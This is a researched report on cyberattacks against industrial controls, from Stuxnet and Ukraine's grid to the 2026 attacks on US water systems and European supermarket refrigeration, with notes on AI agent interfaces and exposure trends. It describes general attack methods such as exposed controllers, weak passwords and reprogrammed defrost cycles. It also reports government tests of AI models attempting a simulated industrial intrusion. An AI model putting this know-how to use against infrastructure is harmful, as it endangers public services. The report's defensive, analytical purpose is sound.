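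| Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton), 2017 | Remote | Months, possibly years | Two unplanned shutdowns | Staff investigated and restarted |
| Oldsmar waterworks, Florida, 2021 (disputed) | Remote, or none | Unknown | None | Operator reset a chemical dose |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Remote, office computers only | About a week | Company stopped its pipeline for five days | Staff restarted it |
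| Iranian steel works, 2022 (disputed) | Presumably remote | Unknown | Spilled molten steel and a fire, according to the attackers | Unknown |
| Lviv heating, Ukraine, 2024 | Remote | About nine months | Over 600 buildings without heating for almost two days | Staff corrected the controllers |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Remote, exposed control panel | Probably little | Valve open for four hours, no damage | Staff closed it |
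| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Remote | Months at one heat plant | Ruined controllers, but no loss of power or heat | Staff restored or replaced controllers |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Remote, exposed controllers | Unknown | Lost pressure, flooding | Staff ran equipment by hand |
| European shop refrigeration, October and November 2026 | Remote, exposed controllers | Unknown | Spoiled food, some fires reported | Technicians disconnected and reset units |

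Colonial Pipeline's attackers signed in with a leaked password and locked files on the company's office computers. As far as investigators could tell, they never reached the pipeline's controls. The company chose to shut down the pipeline in case the intrusion spread, and workers ran a few smaller lines by hand during the shutdown. The case shows how much a pipeline company depends on its office software, but it isn't evidence that an outsider could control the pumps.

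### Cases that may not have happened as told

In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that someone had remotely raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100 at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000. Utilities add small amounts of lye to make water less acidic. An operator saw the cursor moving on his screen and immediately changed the setting back. Many accounts still describe this as a near-poisoning by hackers.

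Two years later the former city manager said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access, and that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the change. Even in the sheriff's version, nobody drank the water. It would have taken more than a day to reach customers and had to pass other checks first. Oldsmar is poor evidence of what hackers can do, but it does suggest that the plant's software accepted a setting 111 times the usual one, whoever entered it.

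The damage from the cyberattack on Iranian steel works is disputed. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three steel companies, and published a video that appears to show a machine spilling molten metal and starting a fire. The head of one of the companies, Khouzestan Steel, said the attack had failed and had not harmed production. No independent inspection of the plant has been made public.

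The only source for the German steel mill attack is a short passage in the 2014 annual report of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office. It describes attackers who tricked staff by email, moved from the office network into the production network, and caused so many control failures that operators couldn't shut a blast furnace down properly. The BSI had no obvious reason to invent this, but it didn't name the plant, give the date, or establish whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace.

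### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program had to travel on USB sticks or engineers' computers. Symantec traced the infections it knew of to five organizations in Iran, probably including contractors that worked with the plant. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get the program in, but no government has confirmed this.

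Stuxnet did little on an ordinary computer except copy itself. Its damaging part ran only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives, which matched the one at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges there for short periods, weeks apart, while the operators' screens showed normal readings that it had recorded earlier. Staff saw that centrifuges were failing but did not know why.

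Symantec found signs that Stuxnet was in development in 2005 and a working version from 2007. Iran's Natanz enrichment plant seems to have lost most of the affected centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, when it removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The attackers needed detailed plans of the plant, and Symantec thought they also needed a copy of the equipment to practice on. Press reports attribute the attack to the US and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. Iran installed new centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

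So the most destructive confirmed attack took years, and probably two governments, and destroyed about a ninth of the machines at one plant.

### Ukraine, December 2015

The attackers first emailed infected attachments to staff at three regional electricity companies. Once inside the office networks, they stole the passwords that employees used for remote access to the control systems. They then spent months learning how each company ran its grid, since the three used different control software.

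On the afternoon of December 23, the attackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, and some operators watched the cursor move across their screens without being able to stop it. The attackers also wiped computers and jammed a call center with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. They corrupted the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from their desks.

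The companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within one to six hours. Restoring the communication devices took longer, and the companies ran parts of their grids manually for months afterwards.

This recovery depended on having enough people who knew how to run a substation by hand. The Ukrainian companies still had them because they had not automated everything. A company that had cut its field staff after installing remote control would presumably have taken longer to recover.

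### American water systems, July 2026

The July attacks followed months of warnings. In April EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies said that Iranian-affiliated hackers had wiped device settings, tampered with sensors through software and disrupted operators' screens, and that some organizations had lost money as a result. On July 22 the agencies updated FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), adding advice on finding malicious changes in the reusable blocks of code in PLC programs.

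The wave of attacks that utilities noticed began five days later. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported incidents within days. The attackers reached two older models of Rockwell controller over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. A SCADA server then gets no reply from the old address, and an engineer who finds the controller can't log in without the new password.

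The harm then depended on what each controller did. Utilities lost tank or pump readings when the controller was used only for monitoring. When it ran the equipment, the equipment could stop or malfunction, and some utilities reported flooding and lost pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let dirty groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

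Minnesota had more than 30 of the affected communities. One was Braham, a city of about 1,700 people with two public works employees. An operator noticed the problem on Monday, July 27, and the city disconnected its treatment plant from the internet. The mayor said nobody could now change the treatment from outside the plant (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). The attack took the plant offline only briefly, but the two employees continued to have extra work after the water was flowing again.

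A month later CISA gave the first national figure, which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes as "over 100 internet-exposed systems", commonly PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) notes that this counts targeted systems, not successful breaches, and that more than one attacker may have been responsible. Media and state reports put targets in at least 12 states.

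CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That seems inconsistent with CISA's mention of boil-water notices, unless the agency meant disruption beyond a single town. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (2026).

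Intelligence officials said that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but the agencies had reached no definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed Minnesota's officials, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran. The method doesn't rule out many suspects, since an analyst at the water industry's information-sharing center called the attackers' tactics unsophisticated and said many of the controllers had weak passwords or none.

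### European shop refrigeration, October and November 2026

On the night of October 11, attackers started defrost cycles in hundreds of French supermarkets, with temperatures programmed as high as 50°C, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Shop freezers have built-in heaters, which a controller switches on from time to time to melt ice off the evaporator, the cold coil that chills the air.

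CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, listed four families of compromised controllers but did not count the stores affected, so the totals rest on what retailers said. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that the attack affected at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U stores and 80 Carrefour stores. Monoprix said 5 percent of its stores had problems, or about 25 of its 490 in France. These figures add up to just over 500. Playtech's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra supermarketurilor din Europa au provocat pierderi* (2026), a Romanian article citing the trade publication Dark Reading, says about 700. Either total could be right, because two of the retailers' figures are minimums and E. Leclerc, another large chain, gave no figure.

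Similar attacks followed in other countries on the night of November 1. Most of the retailers' figures come from TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. The rest come from Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* and *From France To Sweden* (2026), and from Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe*.

| Retailer | Country | Stores |
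|---|---|---|
| Delhaize | Belgium and Luxembourg | About 40 |
| ICA | Sweden | 23 |
| Carrefour | Belgium | 15 |
| SuperValu | Ireland | 13 |
| Coop | Sweden | 6 or 7 |
| Spar | Belgium | 5 |
| Kesko | Finland | "Only a handful" |
| Selver | Estonia | 1 |

These add up to a little over 100 stores, a fraction of the October number, though the list leaves out at least 17 companies in the Netherlands. Sources disagree on the number of countries. Cybernews counts at least eight, Coker (2026), in *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*, counts nine from a partly different list, and Playtech names ten. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission said only that there had been incidents in multiple member states, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. The attacks in some countries may have been very limited.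 Poland's response team, for example, confirmed attacks on two devices, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over refrigeration cyberattacks*.

A freezer set to 50°C does not necessarily reach that temperature. Fridges at a Belgian butcher's shop reached 18°C, which ruined about 15,000 euros' worth of meat. One French store recorded 80°C, according to Le Monde. Paris prosecutors said the October attack had caused fires at some locations, but Les Mousquetaires, which owns Intermarché, had reports of smoke and none of fire, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*.

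No official figure exists for the losses. Two stores in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost 270,000 euros' worth of stock between them. If all 700 French stores had lost the same amount on average, the total would be about 95 million euros. If each had lost as much as the Belgian butcher, it would be about 10 million. UA.News' *Cyberattack hits hundreds of French supermarkets* reports that Intermarché's chief executive spoke of tens of millions across the country, which is within that range.

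The attackers probably got in by simple means. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, blamed "direct exposure to the internet" and weak passwords, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Caught cold* (2026), although investigators have not published exactly how the attackers got in. Danfoss, which made many of the controllers, said that most were older models that it no longer updated. Securing a company's central network does not necessarily protect the refrigeration in its stores. ICA said that all 23 of its stores had connected their refrigeration outside the company's centrally managed network. Colruyt, the group behind the five Belgian Spar stores, said that independent owners ran them and had their own refrigeration systems.

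Nobody has claimed responsibility. There were no reports of ransom demands, which would have made little sense once the food had thawed. An analyst at the security company Sophos thought the most likely culprits were a state showing what it could do or one person with a personal motive.

Freezers also broke down at six or more American military shops in August. The Defense Department is treating this as suspected hacking, though it isn't clear whether investigators have found the cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that an attack turned cold rooms at France's blood service to 110°C, though that is more likely a setting than a temperature any room reached. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reported that an Iranian-sponsored attack had destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food processor. If that is correct, it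 is one of the few cases in which attackers broke the machinery itself.

### People on site

Stuxnet is the only case in the table in which someone had to bring the software to the site, knowingly or not. At Maroochy, the attacker, Vitek Boden, had to drive within radio range of the pumping stations, and police caught him with the equipment in his car. In the other cases where the access is known, the attackers worked over a network.

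Some remote attacks still took months to prepare, as in Ukraine. Attackers can skip most of that work when equipment is exposed to the internet. In April 2025 hackers fully opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam whose control panel had a weak password. About 500 extra liters of water a second ran out for four hours, far less than the river could carry. The Norwegian police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

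People at the equipment limited the harm in most of these cases. A crew can prevent damage if it notices the fault, arrives and takes over before anything spoils or breaks. Suppose a town of 1,700 people uses 170,000 gallons of water a day and has 130,000 in its tank when an attacker stops the pumps. The water will last about 18 hours. An operator who checks the tank every morning will probably find the problem in time, and can start a pump by hand.

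Operators have less time to respond when an attack hits freezers, and the attackers struck at night, when nobody was watching. At an ICA store in Stockholm, the attack came at about 2 a.m. and employees didn't notice until hours later, when everything in the freezers was ruined. In Belgium, by contrast, a refrigeration company called out its technicians at 1 a.m. and spent the night disconnecting units from the network. The time to respond to an attack on a heating system is somewhere in between. In Lviv, staff had to restore controls that served more than 600 buildings, and residents went almost two days without heat in freezing weather.

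Manual operation also has to be possible. The FBI and EPA listed manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each water utility was affected in July. The town's operator can start a pump at the pump house only if the panel there has a hand switch and the operator remembers how to use it.

### What stayed broken

Power came back in Ukraine and heat in Lviv, but other attacks did lasting damage. Natanz lost centrifuges, and the German mill apparently lost the use of a blast furnace for some time. The spoiled food and spilled sewage could not be recovered, although the shops could restock once their freezers worked.

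Several attacks damaged control equipment but not the machinery it controlled. On December 29, 2025, attackers ruined controllers at the points where more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms connect to the grid. The farms kept producing power, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely, and someone had to repair the controllers on site. On the same day, security software stopped an attempt to wipe computers at a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. Investigators disagreed about which Russian group was responsible.

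Damage of this kind disconnects a site until somebody visits it, which is expensive for a company with hundreds of sites and few crews. It has little effect on the public unless the equipment needs frequent commands.

### Why stopping equipment is easier than breaking it

Any controller that can start a pump can also stop it, and the stop command is the same at every site that uses that model of controller. An attacker who only wants to cause an interruption can send the command without knowing what the pump is for. The attacker in July 2026 needed to know even less, because changing a controller's password works whatever the controller is connected to. Someone with wide access and little knowledge can therefore affect 30 towns in a week.

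To destroy a machine, an attacker usually needs knowledge of that particular machine. The attacker has to push it past its limits for long enough to break it, without an operator noticing, and get around protections meant to prevent the same damage from happening by accident. Stuxnet did all of this because its makers had studied one plant for years, and it would have done nothing to a plant with different motors.

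In 2017, the Triton attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are separate computers used only to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to get past this protection and failed. If they had gained full control of the controllers, a later fault in the plant could have led to an explosion or a gas leak. Instead, their software made the controllers detect a problem and shut the plant down, and investigators found the software after the second shutdown. Staff had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows reprogramming, which NIST advises against.

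Dragos has argued that the 2016 attack near Kyiv was also meant to do more than it did. In its analysis, the attackers opened the breakers and then tried to disable the protective relays, devices that cut the current when it becomes dangerous. Crews restoring power by hand might then have connected damaged or overloaded lines without protection. The attackers made mistakes when trying to disable the relays, and the blackout lasted about an hour. Dragos inferred this plan from the code. If it is right, the attack is worrying because the usual way of restoring power could have endangered the crews.

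Software can destroy a large machine that lacks the right protection. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breaker. Utilities have since been able to buy relays that guard against this attack.

The attackers who targeted the refrigerators had little apparent skill, but they destroyed millions of euros' worth of goods without pushing any equipment past its limits. The refrigerators already had heaters, and the controllers already had a command to run them. Food can be ruined by short exposure to conditions that don't harm a freezer. The same is true of blood, vaccines and the plants in a greenhouse in winter. In these cases an interruption of a few hours is enough to cause damage, and the attacker needs no special knowledge of the machine.

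Cyberattacks may have caused little destruction partly because governments are saving access they already have, as well as because such attacks are difficult. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of some infrastructure companies for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies this. Reporting is also incomplete, since a company may describe damage from a hack as a breakdown, or never discover the hack.

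At least one American organization found that someone had altered the programs in its PLCs at several sites, which looks more like preparation for damage than the rest of the July 2026 record does. According to the July 22 advisory, such changes can let a system become unsafe without alerting the operators. Stuxnet hid its effects in a similar way, but its makers first had to get into an isolated plant, while these controllers were on the public internet. The agencies have not reported any equipment broken by this method.

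### The attacks that were missing in 2020

*When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) asks why there had been so few attacks on exposed industrial equipment, even though security researchers had been predicting them for almost a decade. Mirai is a program that infected hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic.

The opportunity was plainly there. They followed about 10,000 exposed industrial devices for up to four years and found that most kept the same internet address and stayed connected, and that fewer than a quarter ever received a software update. They then looked for attackers in three places:

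- A security company gave them a year of records from 120 decoys in 22 countries. Out of 80,000 interactions, about 1,000 tried to change how a device behaved, and all but nine of those were versions of Mirai trying to get into a decoy router. Nine used an industrial protocol.
- They searched more than 70 million posts on hacking forums. About 13,000 contained a relevant term, but fewer than 30 discussions had any real content about industrial equipment.
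- They checked about 150,000 internet addresses a day that had Mirai infections. Fewer than 1 percent also had an industrial device, and the infected machine there was probably a router at the same address.

Dodson and colleagues gave an economic explanation for criminals' lack of interest in industrial controllers. An attack written for one model of controller might reach a few thousand devices, while there are billions of webcams and phones. Test equipment can cost thousands of dollars. Controllers hold no personal files worth a ransom and have little spare computing power to steal. They also do different things at each site, so an attacker can't predict what a change will do. The police have also taken attacks on industry more seriously than most cybercrime.

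The researchers expected interest to grow as manufacturers moved to common operating systems and more powerful devices, which would make industrial equipment more like webcams. They also thought small owners might be rational not to pay for protection, since it could cost as much as the controller and nobody had shown that a small site was likely to be attacked.

Attacks have come since then, but mostly not for the reason Dodson and colleagues gave. The equipment that failed in 2026 was old. One of the two Rockwell models attacked in July, the MicroLogix 1400, appears in the sample scan result in their paper. They also found that nearly 60 percent of exposed Rockwell devices were on cellular connections, and cellular modems were CISA's main concern six years later. They described the July targets quite accurately but concluded that few people wanted to attack them.

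The study's economic argument assumed that attackers wanted money and would have to develop special software to get it. Someone who wants to embarrass a government or frighten the public doesn't need a payout, and changing a password requires no new software. The study allowed for ideological motives but judged that they were absent for industrial equipment at the time. This was probably right in 2020, before the wars in Ukraine and Iran gave hackers on several sides a reason to attack foreign utilities. Nobody has firmly identified the 2026 attackers, so their motives are uncertain.

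The argument about variety is stronger. Exposed controllers vary widely around the world, but one integrator's customers or one chain's shops can have nearly identical equipment. The FBI and EPA noted that similar setups may have let the July attackers repeat their successes. Mirai infected far more devices, but an attack on 30 towns in one state or 300 shops in one group is enough to make national news.

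The change had begun before 2026. ENISA counted almost 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025 and classed 18.2 percent, or nearly 900, as aimed at operational technology, according to OODA Loop's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*. Many of these presumably had no physical effect. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* of several recent incidents involving industrial controls exposed to the internet, including one at a water facility.

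An exposed controller still has a good chance of being left alone. CISA counted about 100 water systems in July, or about 1 for every 400 industrial hosts that Censys finds in the United States. The odds were much worse for a water utility, because many of those hosts control heating in buildings. In 2020, a small town deciding whether to buy a firewall had no example of a similar town that had suffered for lack of one, but there are now more than 30 in Minnesota.

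Dodson and colleagues also listed the need for expertise among the things that kept attackers away, and AI systems may be reducing that need. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated industrial network in which an attacker has to complete seven steps to disrupt a cooling tower. In a paper from March 2026, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never more than three. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, it also failed to finish, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

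## Whether the reachable share is growing or shrinking

Whether software's reach is growing depends on which kind of reach one means. If the town with two wells puts its pump house modem behind a VPN, strangers can no longer contact the pump, but the operator can still start it from home. Exposure has fallen, while the town's own software controls as much as before. The table shows how some common decisions affect what is connected to its operator or maker, what is exposed to anyone, and what owners open to strangers' programs.

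| Decision | Connected | Exposed | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town fits a modem to a well that staff used to visit | Up | Up, if the modem has a public address | Same |
| The town puts the modem behind a VPN | Same | Down | Same |
| The town unplugs the modem | Down | Down | Same |
| A shop adds an interface for AI agents | Same | Up | Up |
| The shop blocks AI agents from its website | Same | Same | Down |
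| A country bars a foreign maker from controlling inverters | Same, if a local firm takes over | Same | Same |

### Savings and legal mandates

Owners keep adding remote control mainly because it saves money every day. Hypothetically, if running a small plant by hand takes two extra hours a day at $40 an hour, the extra labor costs $29,200 a year, or about $17 per resident in a town the size of Braham. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said that another employee would strain the budget, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center.

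Some operators still refuse remote control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has deliberately kept it out of his wastewater system because, he said, keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). He might change his mind if remote control became easier and cheaper to secure.

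Governments are also requiring electronic transactions. Banks in the euro area have had to offer customers instant transfers since October 2025. In the US, a March 2025 executive order required federal agencies to stop issuing most paper cheques by the end of September. Since January 2026, most Belgian companies have had to invoice each other with structured data, which a program can read without a clerk retyping it. From July 2030, EU law will require the same for invoices between companies in different member states, such as the one the company in Lyon received from Rotterdam.

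These laws remove required human steps from records and payments. Reducing physical work takes machines, which are also increasing in number. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Most of them work inside factories and can't be given orders from outside. Anyone with the app can summon a Waymo robotaxi, however, and Waymo's weekly robotaxi rides rose by about 60 percent between April 2025 and February 2026.

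### Interfaces for AI agents

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. A company that adopts it runs a small program called an MCP server. The server lists the available actions, such as "look up an order", in a form a model can read, and carries out the ones the model requests. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025.

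The main benefit of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to services, is less work for developers. Without a common standard, connecting five models to 20 services takes up to 100 connections. With MCP, each model and service needs only one, or 25 in total. But an MCP server often passes requests to an API that already existed, and a customer usually still has to sign in. In those cases, MCP makes it easier to use services that software could already reach, but doesn't add new ones.

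Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up over 60 percent in nine months from about 183,000 in October 2025. The count is a poor measure of how many services have been opened to agents, because it includes MCP servers but also programs such as Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers.

Much of the increase looks accidental. The number of exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, rose by 169 percent, and the number for LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from several companies, rose by 97 percent. Attackers have exploited flaws in both. LiteLLM holds its owner's access keys for every model provider it uses, so few owners would want strangers to reach it. People seem to be installing useful software faster than they secure it, as with water utilities' operator screens.

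### Rules that limit connection

Official advice to disconnect equipment from the public internet usually still lets operators reach it remotely. In July CISA urged water utilities to remove controllers from the public internet as soon as possible, and told those that needed remote access to route it through a VPN or gateway. A utility can follow this advice and keep every remote function it had. Rockwell Automation also tells customers not to connect its controllers directly to the internet.

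The EU's NIS2 directive makes cybersecurity a legal duty in 18 sectors, including energy, water and transport. Organizations must control who has access to their systems, manage risks from suppliers and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The most important ones face fines of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and most missed the deadline. The directive generally leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover.

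From December 11, 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected devices and software to sell them with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. Devices must be connected to receive these updates, so the act may reduce exposure but also encourage makers to keep a permanent link to their products.

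The act will do little for equipment already in place. According to the security company Forescout (2026), Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100, one of the two controller models attacked in July, in 2022 and is not expected to issue further fixes. The towns that still use it would have to replace or isolate it.

Some laws restrict who may control equipment. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 that stops companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. A 10-kilowatt home system is far below that limit. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if somebody else controls them. A US rule bars the sale of cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity software from model year 2027, and with such hardware from model year 2030. Cars sold in the US will still accept remote commands, but different companies will send them.

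Other laws protect people who don't want to use software. Norwegian shops with staff must accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner, and most New York City shops have had to take cash since 2020. A 2024 ordinance in the Brussels region requires public offices to remain available in person, by phone and by post. Programs can still pay bills and submit forms under these laws, but businesses and governments can't make the electronic route the only one. This also preserves some manual fallback for outages.

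### Websites that turn programs away

A recipe site that depends on advertising earns nothing when a program reads its pages, and may lose a reader who would otherwise have visited. Many sites therefore try to keep programs out. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. Stronger measures include requiring a login, setting puzzles and blocking visitors that behave like programs.

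Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and has let some sites charge crawlers for each page. The payment system uses the HTTP 402 status code, as x402 does. Charging may open some sites that would otherwise stay closed, though only to programs whose owners will pay.

American courts have treated reading public pages more leniently than entering accounts. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the main US law against hacking, because anyone could see the profiles without a password. LinkedIn later won on contract grounds because hiQ had accepted its user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In 2024 a judge found that Meta's terms did not prevent Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

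A program that uses someone's account may need the site's permission as well as the account holder's. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told it to stop, but it continued. In 2016 the same appeals court held that continuing broke the hacking law, despite the users' consent. The judges compared the company to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If the man brings a shotgun and the bank throws him out, his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

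Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises that question about an AI agent that shops through its user's account. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, finding that Perplexity probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later. Perplexity's best argument is that an agent only does what its user could do by hand. Amazon's best argument is that it runs the store and can set conditions for entry, which fits the Power Ventures decision better.

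European law also lets website owners forbid automated copying in their terms, even where no copyright or database right protects the data. The EU's highest court held this in 2015, in a case that the airline Ryanair brought against a price comparison site.

But legislators can override an owner's refusal, as the EU did when it made banks give other companies' software access. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required makers of connected products to let users see the data their devices generate and share it with a company of their choice. Under the Act, a homeowner can have an energy program read an inverter's output, but has no general right to have the program switch the inverter off. So far, lawmakers have mostly required owners to let other programs read data, and have required them to let those programs take actions mainly in payments.

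### What owners did after attacks

Attacks give owners the strongest reason to disconnect. After the July attack, Braham took its water plant off the internet and restored the water within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. New Ulm Journal (2026) reported on August 8 that staff were still running the plant by hand. This is the clearest known example of an owner giving up remote control, but the public reports cover less than two weeks. The city was still weighing its options and may since have reconnected the plant through a safer link.

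Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, instead restored its remote links after the attack cut communications with two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated*, report that the links were back within about two days and that crews kept the system running in the meantime. Remote links save much more driving in a city with 16 affected sites than in one with a single treatment plant.

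Counts of exposed equipment show whether such decisions change the total. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four kinds of device that Iranian-linked hackers had attacked or shown interest in.

| Device | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers and operator screens | 1,697 | 1,649 | -2.8% |
| Orpak fuel station software | 123 | 85 | -30.9% |
| Red Lion industrial equipment | 2,639 | 2,303 | -12.7% |
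| Niagara building controls | 43,167 | 40,200 | -6.9% |

All four counts fell, but the declines are small for devices with this history. Hackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers in late 2023 and early 2024, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*. The Niagara count had jumped above 62,000 in September 2025, for reasons Censys couldn't explain, so a fall of 3,000 may mean little. Censys knows of no Iranian attack on Niagara systems.

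In Israel, the number of exposed Unitronics devices fell from May 2025, when concern about Iranian hackers was rising, to its lowest level in August and September. It then rose steadily to nearly 200 by March 2026, 12 percent more than in June 2025. Censys doesn't claim that the threat caused the decline, but if it did, some owners seem to have disconnected their devices while they were worried and reconnected them a few months later.

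The Rockwell controllers attacked in July 2026 are a more direct test. Forescout found 2,224 MicroLogix 1400 controllers exposed worldwide on August 3, 1,706 of them in the US. TechRadar reports that Securin, another security company, found 791 still online on November 17. If the two companies counted the same way, the number fell in 15 weeks by 64 percent if Securin's figure is worldwide, or by 54 percent if it covers only the US. Either would be a much stronger response than the one to earlier attacks. But TechRadar gives neither the region nor the counting method, and the count depends heavily on the method.

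*After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026), a study for the security company Flare, compares two counts of exposed Rockwell devices in the US made at about the same time. Censys found 2,945 and Flare found 1,610. Many devices also appear in some scans but not others. Flare found 1,512 in a single collection but 2,810 over a month, after removing decoys. Changing addresses could not explain the difference, because only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices had appeared at more than one address. A controller missing from one scan may have a poor cellular connection.

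The same caution applies to earlier declines. Censys's American count was 3,891 on April 7, the day EPA and other agencies warned utilities about Iranian-affiliated hackers, and had fallen 24 percent by July 30. Cheek thinks some of the drop could come from owners disconnecting equipment and some from unreliable links. Forescout's worldwide count, which uses a different search engine, rose slightly, from 4,169 in June to 4,407 a week after the July attacks.

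The decline is clearer over a longer period. Forescout's count of exposed Rockwell controllers fell 47 percent between March 2020 and June 2026, before the July attacks. The replacement of old equipment and changes in mobile networks may have contributed as much as fear of hackers. The total number of exposed industrial hosts has barely changed since 2024, so other makers' equipment must be offsetting at least part of Rockwell's decline.

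Many owners would struggle to disconnect their equipment. Cheek found that about a third of the hosts in Censys's Rockwell data were cellular modems with a controller behind them, so a town that secures its controller may leave the modem open, or not know it is there. Shops also have to consider the service companies that monitor their equipment. Authorities in Belgium, Ireland and Germany advise taking a widely used Danfoss refrigeration controller's management pages off the internet, according to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* advises owners to check their contracts and insurance before cutting off a service company's data feed, and to arrange protected access so that monitoring can continue.

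### The case for growth

An owner who compares costs has good reason to keep a plant connected, because running it by hand would cost money every day and an attack is unlikely. CISA counted just over 100 targeted water systems in July, and McLaughlin puts the number of American water and wastewater systems at more than 150,000. If every month were as bad as July, an average system would have about a 0.8 percent chance of being targeted each year, or once in 125 years. The damage might also be small, as in Braham, which lost its pump for a couple of hours.

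An exposed system faces far greater risk, but a VPN removes most of that risk and keeps the savings. New equipment also tends to arrive connected, and owners rarely disconnect it. Rob Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he doubted that even another attack would bring the needed changes. He thought senior officials would first have to persuade people to pay more for water and power.

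### The case for contraction

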